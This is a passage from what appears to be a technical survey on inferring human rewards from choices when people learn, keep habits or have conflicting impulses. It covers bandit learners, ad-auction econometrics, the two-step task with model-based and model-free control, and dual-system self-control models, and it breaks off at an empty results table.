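The learner in this proof takes the best action from the first day, so it hardly learns. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* contains a counterexample that is harder to dismiss because its learner does explore. In a record of T choices, it chooses at random about T^(2/3) times and then commits to the option with the best average so far. Over a million choices, about 10,000 are random, or 1% of the record, and the average regret vanishes as T grows. The random choices do not depend on the rewards, and the rest show only which option had the best average. Exploration reveals the size of rewards only if the learner adjusts it in response to the outcomes.

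### Counting the choices of a Boltzmann learner

A Boltzmann learner keeps choosing inferior actions, and does so more often the closer they are to the best one. The observer can therefore use the share of choices that went to each action, p_t(a):

R_t(a) = (1/β) [ln p_t(a) − average of ln p_t over all actions]

Subtracting the average fixes the level of the rewards, which can't be inferred from the choices. With 75 coffees, 25 teas and β = 1, the formula gives a reward difference of 1.10, the same as the ordinary Boltzmann likelihood. Both ignore the order of the choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ignoring learning does no harm in the long run if the learner's estimates converge fast enough.

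The estimate can converge slowly. Suppose someone drinks tea for 25 mornings, then discovers that coffee is worth 1 more and chooses it 73% of the time. The estimated difference in value will be about 0.20 after 100 mornings, 0.91 after 1,000 and 0.99 after 10,000.

The proof separates two sources of error. The observed shares differ from the learner's average choice probabilities by chance, and those average probabilities differ from the final ones because the learner started out wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in the estimated rewards at step t is at most

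(2/βκ) √(2 ln(2|A|T/δ) / (t − 1)) + f(t − 1) / (κ(t − 1))

Here |A| is the number of actions, and κ is the lowest probability of any action in either the record so far or the final policy. Dividing by κ is necessary because the formula for R_t takes logarithms, which magnify errors in small probabilities.

The guarantee is strongest for someone who is neither very random nor very consistent. A higher β makes choices follow value more closely, but it also makes bad actions rarer, which lowers κ. For two drinks that differ in value by 1, the factor 2/(βκ) is 42 at β = 0.1, 7.4 at β = 1, 60 at β = 5 and about 4,400 at β = 10.

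Even then, the guarantee is weak. With β = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound after 1,000 choices is about 1.1, which is more than the whole difference between the drinks, even before adding any error by the learner. The usual sampling error would be only about 0.04, so the observer will typically do much better than the theorem guarantees. The theorem also includes errors only from after the learner has tried every action, which might never happen on a film service with thousands of titles. The observer still has to know β.

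Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some algorithm keeps the total KL error for a Boltzmann learner below a multiple of β√(|A|T) when there is only one state, and that a similar limit holds for several states. In the one-state case, a weaker result follows from the theorem. If every reward estimate is within e of the truth, acting on the estimates loses at most 2e and the KL error is at most 2βe, so the average loss and average KL error also shrink once the learner has tried every action. It is not known whether an observer can avoid the penalty for rarely chosen actions and the long wait for the learner to try them all.

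### What knowing the algorithm adds

If the observer does know the learner's algorithm, even a no-regret learner can reveal how much worse the other options are. Guo and colleagues show this for a learner who tries all the options in turn and permanently drops one when its average reward falls more than 2√(2 ln T / n) behind the best, where n is the number of times each option has been tried. When the learner drops an option, the difference in average reward must be close to this threshold, which the observer can calculate by counting tries.

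Suppose someone plans 10,000 café visits and alternates between two cafés until they abandon one. If they abandon it after 115 visits to each, its coffee is worse by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference is about 0.5 if they abandon it after 295 visits to each, and about 0.3 if they abandon it after 819.

A similar calculation works for a learner who adds a bonus to each option's average, with a larger bonus for options they have tried less, and picks the highest total. When this learner switches from a worse option back to the best one, the two totals are nearly equal, so the difference in bonuses gives the difference in averages. An observer who knows the form of the bonus but not its size can still work out, for example, that one option falls twice as far short of the best as another.

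Guo and colleagues show that, without knowing the learner's algorithm, counting how often it tries a bad option is not enough to estimate how much worse that option is. Good learners typically try a bad option about ln T/Δ² times, where T is the number of rounds and Δ is the gap between that option and the best one. But this formula holds only up to a multiplier that varies between options, and the error from guessing the multiplier does not shrink as the record gets longer.

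They tested their methods on simulated learners, some of which chose among battery-charging procedures with realistic lifetimes, and left learners who choose partly at random for later work. Petriconi and colleagues study such learners and allow the learner's algorithm to differ somewhat from the one the observer assumes. Their bound on the error grows with the difference between the two algorithms' choice probabilities and with the difference between the beliefs the algorithms would form from the same experience. This is a useful middle ground, though their method recovers only the learner's beliefs.

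*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer who can send signals and payments to no-regret learners in a repeated game can learn their rewards to any precision, whatever algorithms they use. For example, the payment it takes to get a daily coffee drinker to switch to tea shows how much more they value coffee, which watching them drink coffee would not.

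### Bids as evidence of value

In a market, prices can replace those payments. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) studies auctions in which advertisers bid for places beside search results. A higher bid gets a better place and more clicks, at a higher cost. The search engine can work out how many clicks any other bid would have won and what they would have cost. The only part of the advertiser's reward it doesn't know is v, the value of a click.

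Nekipelov and colleagues assume that the advertiser's average regret is at most ε, compared with the best single bid in hindsight. For every alternative bid b, this means

v ΔP(b) ≤ ΔC(b) + ε

where ΔP(b) is the number of extra clicks per period that b would have won and ΔC(b) is the extra cost. Bids that would have won more clicks put an upper limit on v, and bids that would have won fewer put a lower limit on it.

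For example, suppose an advertiser gets 100 clicks a day for $100. A higher bid would have brought 120 clicks for $140, and a lower one 80 clicks for $70. If the advertiser has no regret, the 20 extra clicks are worth at most $40, and the 20 clicks the lower bid would have lost are worth at least $30. A click is worth between $1.50 and $2. If the advertiser's regret could be as high as $10 a day, the range widens to between $1 and $2.50.

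This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof. The coffee drinker's two unknown rewards had no common scale, but here the observer already knows the cost in dollars and needs to find only one more number.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine Bing advertisers who changed their bids often. They estimated each value by choosing the one with the lowest regret, measured as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. The advertisers typically bid about 60% of their estimated value. Roughly 30% of the ads in each account were consistent with almost no regret, and the rest had regrets spread fairly evenly up to 40%. But the true values were unknown, so these results can't show whether the estimates were right. The researchers also picked these advertisers because software probably set their bids, so the results are weak evidence about how people learn.

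### A test with known values

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) had data that could test the estimates. In their experiment, 120 people in groups of five bid for advertising places in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. The experimenters randomly assigned each member of a group a different value per click: 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins. Half of the groups knew their values. The other half had to work out their values from their earnings, so they more closely resemble people still discovering what they like. The payment rule also varied between groups. Half played under GSP, which search engines commonly use, and half under VCG, which makes bidding one's true value the best strategy whatever the others do.

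Regret fell over the session, but people changed their bids more and more often, even under VCG when they knew their values. In the second half, players with the highest value earned less than 6% below what the best fixed bid would have earned, while players with the lowest value earned more than 50% below it. The low-value players kept bidding too much. Nisan and Noti suggest that they were frustrated by repeatedly getting the worst places. Since the values were assigned at random, differences in education or ability can't explain the gap.

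Estimating each person's value as the one that minimizes their regret gave a typical error of 23.4% under VCG, the same as averaging their bids. Under GSP the error was 25.5%, against 28.9% and 30.6% for two methods that assume the bidders are in equilibrium, where nobody could gain by changing their bid. For the lowest-value players under GSP, the estimates averaged 137% of the true value. An observer who assumed low regret would conclude that these people valued clicks more than the experimenters paid for them. If they enjoyed winning for its own sake, the observer would be partly right, because the assigned values measure only the money.

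The regret curve contains more information than its lowest point. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2017) averages all the candidate values, weighting each by exp(−k × regret), where k sets how strongly people avoid regret. In one example, a player could take a risky option worth x when the opponent played left and nothing otherwise, or a safe option worth 9 or 10. Opponents played left 68% of the time, but the player took the risky option only 11% of the time. The value of x with the lowest regret was 13. Regret rose more slowly below 13 than above it, because the player took the risky option so rarely that those choices would have lost little even if x were lower. The weighted average was therefore lower than 13. With k = 3 it was 10.2, compared with a true value of 10.

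The table gives the root-mean-square error, in coins, for the bidding experiment. The last row is the error from ignoring the bids and guessing the average value, 33, for everyone.

| Method | VCG | GSP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assume equilibrium | 6.46 | 9.73 and 9.87 |
| Lowest regret | 6.26 | 8.02 |
| Average weighted by regret | 4.22 | 5.09 |
| Guess 33 | 8.49 | 8.49 |

Under GSP, choosing the value with the lowest regret was barely better than guessing, and the equilibrium methods were worse. The weighted average did much better under both rules, though part of its advantage may come from pulling extreme estimates towards the middle, where most of the true values were. It also had the lowest error in 108 sessions of two-player games like the one above, with an error of 2.29 compared with 3.25 for the lowest-regret method. These are among the few tests of reward inference on human learners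 in which the researchers knew the true rewards, at least in money.

### Do people meet either assumption?

The no-regret assumption describes behavior in the limit of infinitely many choices, so no finite experiment can confirm or refute it. *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) reports how total regret grew for 326 people who each made 90 choices among 100 squares on a grid, with known payoffs. A straight line fitted best for 59% of them, which means their average regret per choice was not falling. A power law fitted best for 19%, and a logarithm, the pattern of the best algorithms, for 22%. This is a harsh test because people had fewer choices than options. Averaged over everyone, total regret grew roughly as the number of choices to the power 0.9. If that continued, halving the average regret per choice would take about 1,000 times as many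 choices.

The Boltzmann assumption requires the learner's estimates to converge. The learning models that psychologists usually fit to people have a constant learning rate, so their estimates converge when rewards are fixed, as in the theorem, but keep shifting with recent outcomes when rewards vary. At a learning rate of α = 0.2, the estimate for a regularly chosen option keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation one third that of the rewards, so the total error grows in proportion to T. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave variable rewards as an open question and acknowledge that a learner with limited abilities might never estimate the rewards perfectly.

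A lasting habit can violate both assumptions even after learning is complete. For example, someone with β = 1 and a perseveration weight of φ = 3 may know that coffee is worth 0.2 more than tea but have fallen into a tea routine. If their choice trace changes slowly, they will drink tea about 90% of the time for as long as the routine lasts, and their regret will grow by 0.18 a morning. An observer who copies their last choice will usually pick tea, and one who counts their choices will conclude that tea is worth 2.2 more.

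The auction method can partly check whether a bidder is a no-regret learner, since a bidder with high regret under every possible value of a click can't be one. But the check won't detect an advertiser who set a bid years ago and never revisited it, because almost any constant bid is the best one for some value.

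## Likelihoods that mix model-based and model-free control

People can base everyday choices on outdated values even when they know that something has changed, like an advertiser who never revisits an old bid and so acts on what a click was worth when they set it. According to the cached-value account of habit, a stored value still influences such choices alongside planning. Hybrid models combine stored values with model-based planning, and the controller weight w is the model-based share.

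### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which model-based and model-free control lead to different choices after the same event. On each of 201 trials, a person first chooses between two symbols, here called X and Y. X leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen 30% of the time, and Y does the opposite. Each screen offers two more symbols, and each of those four symbols pays a coin with its own probability. The four probabilities drift independently between 25% and 75%, so participants have to keep learning. They knew that the 70/30 split would never change, but they had to find out which symbol usually led to which screen.

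Suppose someone chooses X, which usually leads to the pink screen, but lands on the blue screen and wins a coin. A model-free learner credits the coin to X and becomes more likely to choose X again. A model-based learner values the blue screen more and becomes more likely to choose Y, which leads there more often. If X had led to the pink screen as usual, a win there would have made both learners more likely to choose X again.

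As a group, the 17 participants showed both patterns. They were more likely to repeat a first choice that had led to a coin, and the size of this increase depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. They also perseverated, tending to repeat their first choice regardless of reward. Individually, 14 showed the model-free pattern and 10 showed the model-based one, including 7 who showed both.

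Daw and colleagues then fitted a hybrid model to each person's choices, using the known payments as rewards. The median w was 0.39, and the middle half of the participants fell between 0.29 and 0.59. By comparing models, they estimated that the hybrid would best describe 48% of the population, with pure model-free learning next at 18%.

### The likelihood, trial by trial

For the first choice on each trial, the hybrid value of a symbol a is

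Q(a) = w Q_MB(a) + (1 − w) Q_MF(a)

and the probability of choosing it is

P(a) = exp(β Q(a) + φ C_a) / Σ exp(β Q(a′) + φ C_a′)

Here C_a is 1 for the symbol the person chose on the previous trial and 0 for the other one, which is a choice trace with τ = 1. The researcher goes through the record in order and does the following on every trial:

1. Work out the model-based values. For X, this is 0.7 times the value of the best symbol on the pink screen plus 0.3 times the value of the best symbol on the blue screen.
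2. Blend them with the stored values of X and Y, and note the log-probability of the choice the person made.
3. Note the log-probability of the second choice too. Nothing is left to plan at that point, so the stored values are enough.
4. Update the stored value of the second symbol from the payment, at learning rate α.
5. Update the stored value of the first symbol, partly from the value of the second symbol and partly from the payment itself. The λ in TD(λ) sets the balance.

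The fitted parameters are those that make the sum of the log-probabilities highest.

For example, let all stored values start at zero, with α = 0.5, β = 5 and φ = 0, and let the payment count in full towards the first symbol (λ = 1). On the first trial the person chooses X and wins a coin worth 1. The stored values of X and the winning symbol both rise to 0.5. If the win came on the blue screen, the model-based values are 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for X and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for Y. The table gives the probability that the person chooses X again.

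| First trial | w = 0 | w = 0.4 | w = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X led to the pink screen, as usual, and a win | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| X led to the blue screen and a win | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.27 |

With w = 0.4, close to the median that Daw and colleagues found, the person usually returns to X after a lucky win on the blue screen, but less often than after a win on the pink one. A positive φ would raise all six numbers.

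This likelihood is still widely used. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* combines it with a model of response times, and *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version with only α, β and w as a baseline. That version omits φ, although the original participants clearly tended to repeat their choices. When researchers know the payments, they can estimate w fairly well. In simulations for *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, the true and fitted values of w correlated at 0.82.

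### Replacing the payments with unknown rewards

To use the hybrid for IRL, the observer replaces each known payment with the unknown worth of an outcome. Suppose the symbols dispense drinks instead of coins. The observer sees which drink came out but not how much the person enjoyed it, and must infer

P(R, w, α, β, φ | choices, outcomes) ∝ P(choices | R, outcomes, w, α, β, φ) × P(R, w, α, β, φ)

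A candidate reward function now enters the likelihood twice. In a task with one-step choices and stored values that start at zero, the two parts are

Q_MB(a) = Σ P(o|a) R_now(o)

Q_MF(a) = α Σ (1 − α)^j R_then(o_j)

The first sum runs over the outcomes o that action a can produce and uses what each is worth to the person today. The second runs over the past times the person chose a, with j = 0 for the latest, and uses what each outcome was worth when the person experienced it. The observer computes the second sum by replaying the person's history under each candidate, as Giles and Chan do for pure learners.

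If each action always has the same outcome, the person's tastes never change and they have plenty of experience, the model-based and model-free values converge. The weight w then makes no difference, and a person under mixed control is indistinguishable from a Boltzmann-rational one, apart from any perseveration. The weight matters while the person is still learning and when the value of an outcome changes.

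The value of w that the observer assumes can even reverse what a choice implies about a person's preferences. Suppose that in the second row of the table the blue screen had dispensed a coffee, and the observer thinks it equally likely that coffee is worth 1 or 0 to this person. On the next trial the person switches to Y. If coffee is worth 0, the chance of a switch was 50%. If it is worth 1, the chance was 73% for a pure planner (w = 1) but only 25% for someone with w = 0.4. So the switch raises the probability that the person likes coffee to 0.59 if the observer assumes w = 1, but lowers it to 0.33 if the observer assumes w = 0.4. The switch is evidence that the person likes coffee only if the assumed w is above 0.71, and below that it is evidence against.

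### When an outcome loses its worth

Outcome devaluation shows the problem most starkly. Suppose action A used to earn something worth 1, and the person has stored that value. The outcome has since become worthless to them, and they know it. Action B is worth 0.5 on both counts. With w = 0.4,

Q(A) = 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

Q(B) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5

With β = 5 and no perseveration, the person still chooses A with probability 0.62. A's hybrid value exceeds B's by 0.5 − w, so the person is more likely to choose B only when w is above 0.5.

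A standard observer who assumes Boltzmann-rational choice and knows that β is 5 would infer that A's outcome is worth ln(0.62/0.38)/5 ≈ 0.1 more than B's, when it is actually worth 0.5 less. More choices of the same kind would make the observer more confident in this wrong estimate, and an assistant that acted on it would keep supplying the outcome the person no longer wants.

An observer who uses the hybrid likelihood can do better with a record from before the change. In that record, the person chose A 92% of the time, which implies a stored advantage of 0.5. After the change, the combined advantage is 0.1. The stored values contribute 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so planning must contribute −0.2. Dividing by w = 0.4 gives the correct current difference, −0.5. But the result is sensitive to the weight. Assuming w = 0.6 would give −0.17, and assuming w = 0.2 would give −1.5.

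Experience soon corrects a stored value. If the person chooses A once, gets the worthless outcome and has a learning rate of 0.2, the stored value falls to 0.8 and Q(A) to 0.48, just below Q(B). (A value-free habit would instead grow stronger with every repetition.) A stored value can therefore mislead an observer for longest when the action still feels as good as before and only the person's longer-term goals have changed, as with the coffee drinker on doctor's orders, who still likes the taste.

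The calculation also assumes that the person blends two values on every trial, as in the formula. The person might instead use one controller on some trials and the other on the rest. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, are agnostic about which is right. In the spoiled-outcome example, someone who planned on a random 40% of trials would choose A with probability 0.58, compared with 0.62 under blending. The difference is small here, but an observer who wants precise reward estimates has to pick one assumption.

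A stored value might also change without new experience. Daw and colleagues scanned their participants' brains and found that prediction errors in the ventral striatum reflected model-based values as well as stored ones, in proportions that matched each person's choices. They had expected this region, which is associated with model-free learning, to reflect stored values alone. One explanation they suggest is that planning helps to train the stored values. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* reports evidence consistent with this. People who knew how their first choice affected the second stage gave ratings that reflected this knowledge, while the ratings of 21 people who had not been told followed reward alone. If planning does change stored values, an observer who computes Q_MF only from the rewards a person has experienced would get it wrong.

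### People who plan with the wrong model

Choices that look partly model-free may come from planning with mistaken beliefs. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) gave participants more detailed instructions, including a story about magic carpets or spaceships that explained the rare transitions. The participants' choices became mostly model-based, with little if any simple model-free influence. In a blog post, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they explain that they had set out to study habits and only wanted to clear up some confusion among their participants. They did not expect the evidence of model-free learning to disappear.

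A poster of the same name by Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) reports a preliminary median w of 0.76 for 21 people who read the carpet story and 0.79 for 24 who read the spaceship story. It also reports simulations of agents that only plan, but with an incorrect model of the task. Some used a model in which choosing a particular first symbol halved the value of whatever came next. Others learned more from outcomes after common transitions than after rare ones. The standard analyses classified both kinds of agent as hybrids.

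Such a belief causes as much trouble for reward inference as a habit does. Suppose the best symbol on each screen is worth 0.5, but a pure planner with β = 5 believes that X is unlucky and halves any reward that follows it. They choose X only 22% of the time. An observer who assumes the planner's beliefs are correct can explain this only by inferring that the best outcome on the blue screen is worth about 0.63 more than the best one on the pink screen. The second choices would do little to correct the error, because each compares two symbols on the same screen.

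Researchers can also mistake model-free control for planning. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) shows that after fairly small changes to the two-stage task, a purely model-free agent can produce the pattern that researchers take as a sign of planning.

But wrong beliefs probably don't explain everything. Morris and Cushman point out that people look more model-free when they are distracted or when less money is at stake, and planning with a wrong model takes no less effort than planning with a right one. A preregistered replication with 59 people and the carpet story again found a mixture of model-based and model-free control. Excluding everyone who had failed a question about the task made no meaningful difference.

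The best recent evidence comes from *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues, 2026). In the first experiment, 504 people chose between coloured options whose positions on the screen varied at random. Participants knew that position was irrelevant and had to get a perfect score on a quiz about the rules. Yet when two new colours appeared, they were about four percentage points more likely to choose the same side again after a win than after a loss. The effect persisted with story-based instructions and, in a second experiment, over three days of practice. Ben-Artzi and colleagues also found it in data from 50 people who had done the two-step task with Feher da Silva and Hare's stories.

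These people understood the task and still stored values that could only cost them money. The effect is small, and it concerns positions rather than the symbols that w applies to, but it is hard to explain as planning with a wrong model. It can also mislead an observer who records only which products people choose. If someone reaches for the left side of a shelf because the last good product came from there, the observer would attribute the choice to taste or noise.

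The weight is not a fixed trait either. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, argue that people adjust their reliance on planning to the demands of the environment. The original task gives them little reason to plan, since Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, found in simulations that planning does not improve accuracy there. A low w in that task may therefore mean only that people avoided the effort of planning, and they might plan more in tasks where it helps.

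The table applies fitted weights from several groups to the spoiled-outcome example, keeping β = 5. The weight for Kool and colleagues' 206 participants comes from the poster. All the weights are medians except Morris and Cushman's, which is a mean.

| Source of the weight | w | Chance of choosing A | A's advantage, as a standard observer infers it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kool and colleagues | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
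| Daw and colleagues | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Morris and Cushman, first experiment | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Feher da Silva and Hare, carpet story | 0.76 | 0.21 | −0.26 |
| Feher da Silva and Hare, spaceship story | 0.79 | 0.19 | −0.29 |

The true difference is −0.5 in every row. The observer would underestimate how much worse A has become even for the most model-based groups, and would prefer A for the first three. An observer who took a weight from the literature could be badly wrong about a particular person in a particular situation.

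### Habits as sequences of actions

Balleine and Dezfouli describe chunked action sequences in rats, which offer another way to explain human behavior without model-free control. They propose that people plan, but sometimes choose a whole sequence of actions and carry it out automatically.

In the two-step task, such a person might choose "X, then the left-hand symbol" as a unit. Suppose a rare transition takes them to the blue screen, where they press left anyway and win. If they register only that the sequence led to a win, they will choose it again, and so repeat X. This repetition looks model-free, although they chose the sequence by planning.

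Morris and Cushman noticed that this explanation depends on the task's rewards. When every trial ends in either a coin or nothing, a planner can treat "coin" as a single outcome that some sequences reach more often than others. If rewards instead range from −5 to 5 points and each final choice has its own end screen, a planner will value the end screens separately and choose the sequence that usually leads to the best one, so the rare transition matters again. In simulations with 1,000 agents of each type, planners who used sequences looked model-free in the first version of the task but not in the second.

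The model-free pattern remained in the second version, which had 96 participants. People who had earned more points were more likely to repeat their first choice, even after a rare transition. Participants also showed signs of using sequences. After a good result, those who repeated their first choice also tended to repeat their second choice quickly, even when they had landed on a different screen.

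In a further experiment, with 197 people in the analysis, all rare transitions led to the same extra screen, whichever symbol the person had chosen first. The points on that screen did not indicate which first choice was better, so a planner should ignore them. But people were more likely to repeat their first choice after doing well there. Their use of sequences, however, depended on results after common transitions and not after rare ones, as expected if planning selects the sequences.

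Morris and Cushman conclude that people use model-free control for single actions and planning for sequences. The choice patterns support this better than the fitted models do, since the best-fitting model differed between the two experiments. Morris and Cushman also acknowledge that some participants may have believed that rare transitions come in streaks, in which case even a planner would respond to the extra screen.

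Sequences create their own problem for IRL, because the later actions in a sequence are not separate choices. A person who presses left on autopilot reveals nothing about how left compares with right on the screen where they happen to be. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by letting the demonstrator choose among "options", each of which is either a single action or a longer routine. The observer sees only the actions, and so adds up the probabilities of all the ways in which options could have produced them:

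P(actions | R) = Σ P(actions | options) Π exp(β Q(s,o)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,o′))

The first sum runs over possible series of options, the product over the options o in one series, and the last sum over the options available in state s. If any run of consecutive actions could be a single routine, there are 512 ways to divide a record of ten actions into routines, and each further action doubles that number.

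Cundy and Filan first tested the method on a simulated taxi driver in a five-by-five grid who knew some useful but imperfect routines. For example, the driver might reach one landmark by first driving to a familiar place next to it. Up to five squares were free to enter, and the observer had to work out which, with about 6.7 million possible reward functions to choose from. The method stayed accurate where standard Bayesian IRL failed, because under the standard model each detour counted as evidence that the driver liked the squares along the way.

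They also applied it to people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players follow links from one Wikipedia article to reach another. Allowing for routines made the observer considerably better at predicting the player's goal. These predictions could be checked because the game assigned the goal, but this also means the players were not pursuing their own preferences. Cundy and Filan's demonstrator also has no stored values. It chooses routines by their current value, so the method would not detect that someone is still acting on what an outcome used to be worth.

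### Methods that come close

No published IRL method appears to fit the full hybrid, with its stored and planned values, to choices with unknown rewards. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), "hybrid" refers to training on a mixture of the expert's data and the learning algorithm's own, and "model-free" describes the observer's computations, not the demonstrator's habits. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model a demonstrator who learns but has no second controller. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) models two systems, but they pursue different rewards, whereas the hybrid's two controllers learn from the same reward.

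Nobody seems to have shown that an observer can recover the rewards and w together, even in simulation.

### Do people allow for habit?

Gershman and colleagues tested whether people take habit into account when they infer each other's goals. Besides the commuter experiment, they ran one about a man starting a new job. His office door opens if he turns the knob clockwise but jams if he turns it anticlockwise, and someone has warned him about this. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise).

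The average was 83 if the knobs in his home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned anticlockwise, so participants expected an old habit to outweigh the warning. In another experiment, the average for the man with the anticlockwise habit was 33 when he was in a hurry and 64 when he hesitated first. Participants also expected more mistakes when he was preoccupied. Researchers have found or expect more model-free control in real people under these conditions.

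One group of 41 people had to explain why the man had turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a colleague in the office for the day. They could choose that he was used to turning knobs that way, that it was an accident, or that he wanted to trap the colleague. When his knobs at home turned anticlockwise, 32 chose habit and one chose the malicious goal. When they turned clockwise, 27 chose accident and five chose the malicious goal. A Boltzmann observer who knew about the warning would have counted the turn as evidence of malice in both cases. Most participants thought him innocent either way, so the difference between one person and five is too small to show that his habit made them less suspicious.

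In the commuter experiments, people were slower to think of habit. Gershman and colleagues told 51 participants that the commuter might have formed a habit, and asked how likely he was to stick to his usual route after between 5 and 100 days. The estimates rose with the number of days and levelled off at around 50%. The number of days made no significant difference to the estimates of 33 others who were asked the same question without any mention of habit. Many participants in the original experiment brought up habit or routine unprompted only after seeing the commuter ignore the shortcut (43% of those who had watched two trips and 57% of those who had watched eight).

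Gershman and colleagues suspect that people attribute too little behavior to habit, perhaps because they are more aware of their own planning than of their routines. Their data can't show whether this is true, because the study did not measure how often a real commuter in the same position would have missed the shortcut.

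## Two systems with two reward functions

The man who turned his office doorknob the wrong way still wanted the door to open. The hybrid model also gives a person a single reward function, and its two controllers disagree only while the stored values are incomplete or out of date. By contrast, more experience may not end a dieter's conflict over a donut, because they already know how donuts taste and what the diet requires.

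A model can give a person two reward functions, r1 for a fast, impulsive system and r2 for a slower, deliberate one. Psychologists often call these systems System 1 and System 2. Alexander Peysakhovich developed an IRL method for such a person in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* and tested it on simulated agents. The observer has to infer both reward functions from the same choices and then decide which one to serve.

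The two kinds of model can overlap. Peysakhovich suggests that model-free learning could produce the impulsive system's reward. After a few donuts, a model-free learner stores a high value for them, but the harm from abandoning the diet arrives too late to lower that value. The deliberate system can plan far enough ahead to take that harm into account. His model leaves out learning, and both its systems plan with fixed rewards.

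### The cost of overriding an impulse

In this model the person maximises the deliberate system's reward minus a cost for overriding the impulsive system. For a single choice, the value of action a is

V(a) = r2(a) − ψ [max r1(a′) − r1(a)]

The term in brackets is the impulsive reward that the person gives up, and ψ sets how much effort it takes to give up each unit.

Suppose r1 is 1 for a donut and 0 for a kale smoothie, while r2 is −1 for the donut and 1 for the smoothie. Taking the donut requires no override, so its value is −1, while the value of the smoothie is 1 − ψ. The person chooses the smoothie if ψ is at most 2.

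Now suppose they choose today what to eat tomorrow. Each system discounts tomorrow's rewards at its own rate, γ1 or γ2, and the impulsive system discounts more steeply. The donut is worth −γ2 and the kale γ2 − ψγ1, so the person chooses kale if ψ is at most 2γ2/γ1. With γ1 = 0.6 and γ2 = 0.99, that limit is 3.3. Someone with ψ = 2.5 will order kale for tomorrow but take the donut if they wait until tomorrow to choose. A person with one reward function and one discount rate would never reverse their choice, because a day's delay shrinks the value of both snacks by the same factor.

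Economists had already used a similar model to explain why people pay to restrict their own future choices. *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) describes a patient long-run self who can influence a series of short-run selves but loses some utility by doing so. The short-run selves care only about the present, so the long-run self can control decisions that affect only the future with very little loss of utility. People can therefore save sensibly while their money is in the bank, yet spend all of a small cash windfall. *Timing and Self-Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) found that a completely short-sighted self makes the model's predictions too sensitive to the exact timing of decisions, and that giving this self some foresight solves the problem.

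In the 2006 model, both selves have the same preferences about what happens today and differ only in how they treat the future. An observer would only have to infer one reward function and decide how patient to be on the person's behalf. Peysakhovich's two systems can have different preferences about eating the donut, even apart from its future effects.

### Naive and sophisticated versions

When an action has later consequences, the cost of overriding an impulse depends on what the impulsive system expects to happen next. Peysakhovich considers two possibilities.

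In the naive version, the impulsive system values each action as if it will be in full control from the next step on. Let Q1\*(s,a) be that value, computed with r1 and γ1, and let V1\*(s) be the highest such value in state s. The person then acts like a planner with discount rate γ2 and the reward

r_naive(s,a) = r2(s,a) − ψ [V1\*(s) − Q1\*(s,a)]

To calculate the likelihood, the observer solves the task once for the impulsive system, uses the result to build r_naive, and solves the task again with that reward. The observer then puts the resulting action values into the usual exponential rule.

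In the sophisticated version, the impulsive system correctly anticipates the policy π that the person will follow. The person maximises V2(s,π) − ψ[V1\*(s) − V1(s,π)], where V1 and V2 are the two systems' values for that policy. Since V1\*(s) does not depend on what the person does, this amounts to maximising V2 + ψV1. The two values shrink at different rates, so the planning algorithm has to keep a separate table for each. In every state it picks the action with the highest combined value, updates both tables, and repeats until they settle. The exponential rule then uses

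Q(s,a) = r2(s,a) + ψ r1(s,a) + γ2 E[V2(s′)] + ψγ1 E[V1(s′)]

The paper's printed version of this formula omits ψ, but its planning algorithm includes it.

The two versions can behave differently on the way to a temptation. Suppose someone with ψ = 0.8 can turn off a street now or walk on to a bakery, where they would refuse a donut. In the naive version, turning off now takes an effort of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, because the impulsive system expects to get the donut one step later and discounts it. Refusing the donut at the bakery would take an effort of 0.8, or 0.79 after the deliberate system's discounting, so the person saves effort by turning off early. In the sophisticated version, the impulsive system expects the refusal, so turning off early saves no effort. Peysakhovich finds the naive version more psychologically plausible but leaves the question to experiments.

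### The donut and kale gridworld

In his test, a simulated agent moves one square at a time on a grid that contains a donut and a kale smoothie, and reaching either one ends the episode. The rewards are the same as in the single-choice example, with γ1 = 0.6, γ2 = 0.99 and ψ = 5.

With ψ this high, an agent next to the donut eats it, but an agent that starts farther away can plan a route to the kale that avoids the temptation. Both versions took a detour around the donut. The sophisticated agent passed one step away, and the naive agent stayed much farther away.

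Peysakhovich generated 50 trajectories from every possible starting square for each kind of agent. The inverse temperature was 100, so the agents nearly always took the action that was best for them. He then fitted three models to each set of trajectories and gave each model the true discount rates.

| Observer's model | Data from the naive agent | Data from the sophisticated agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
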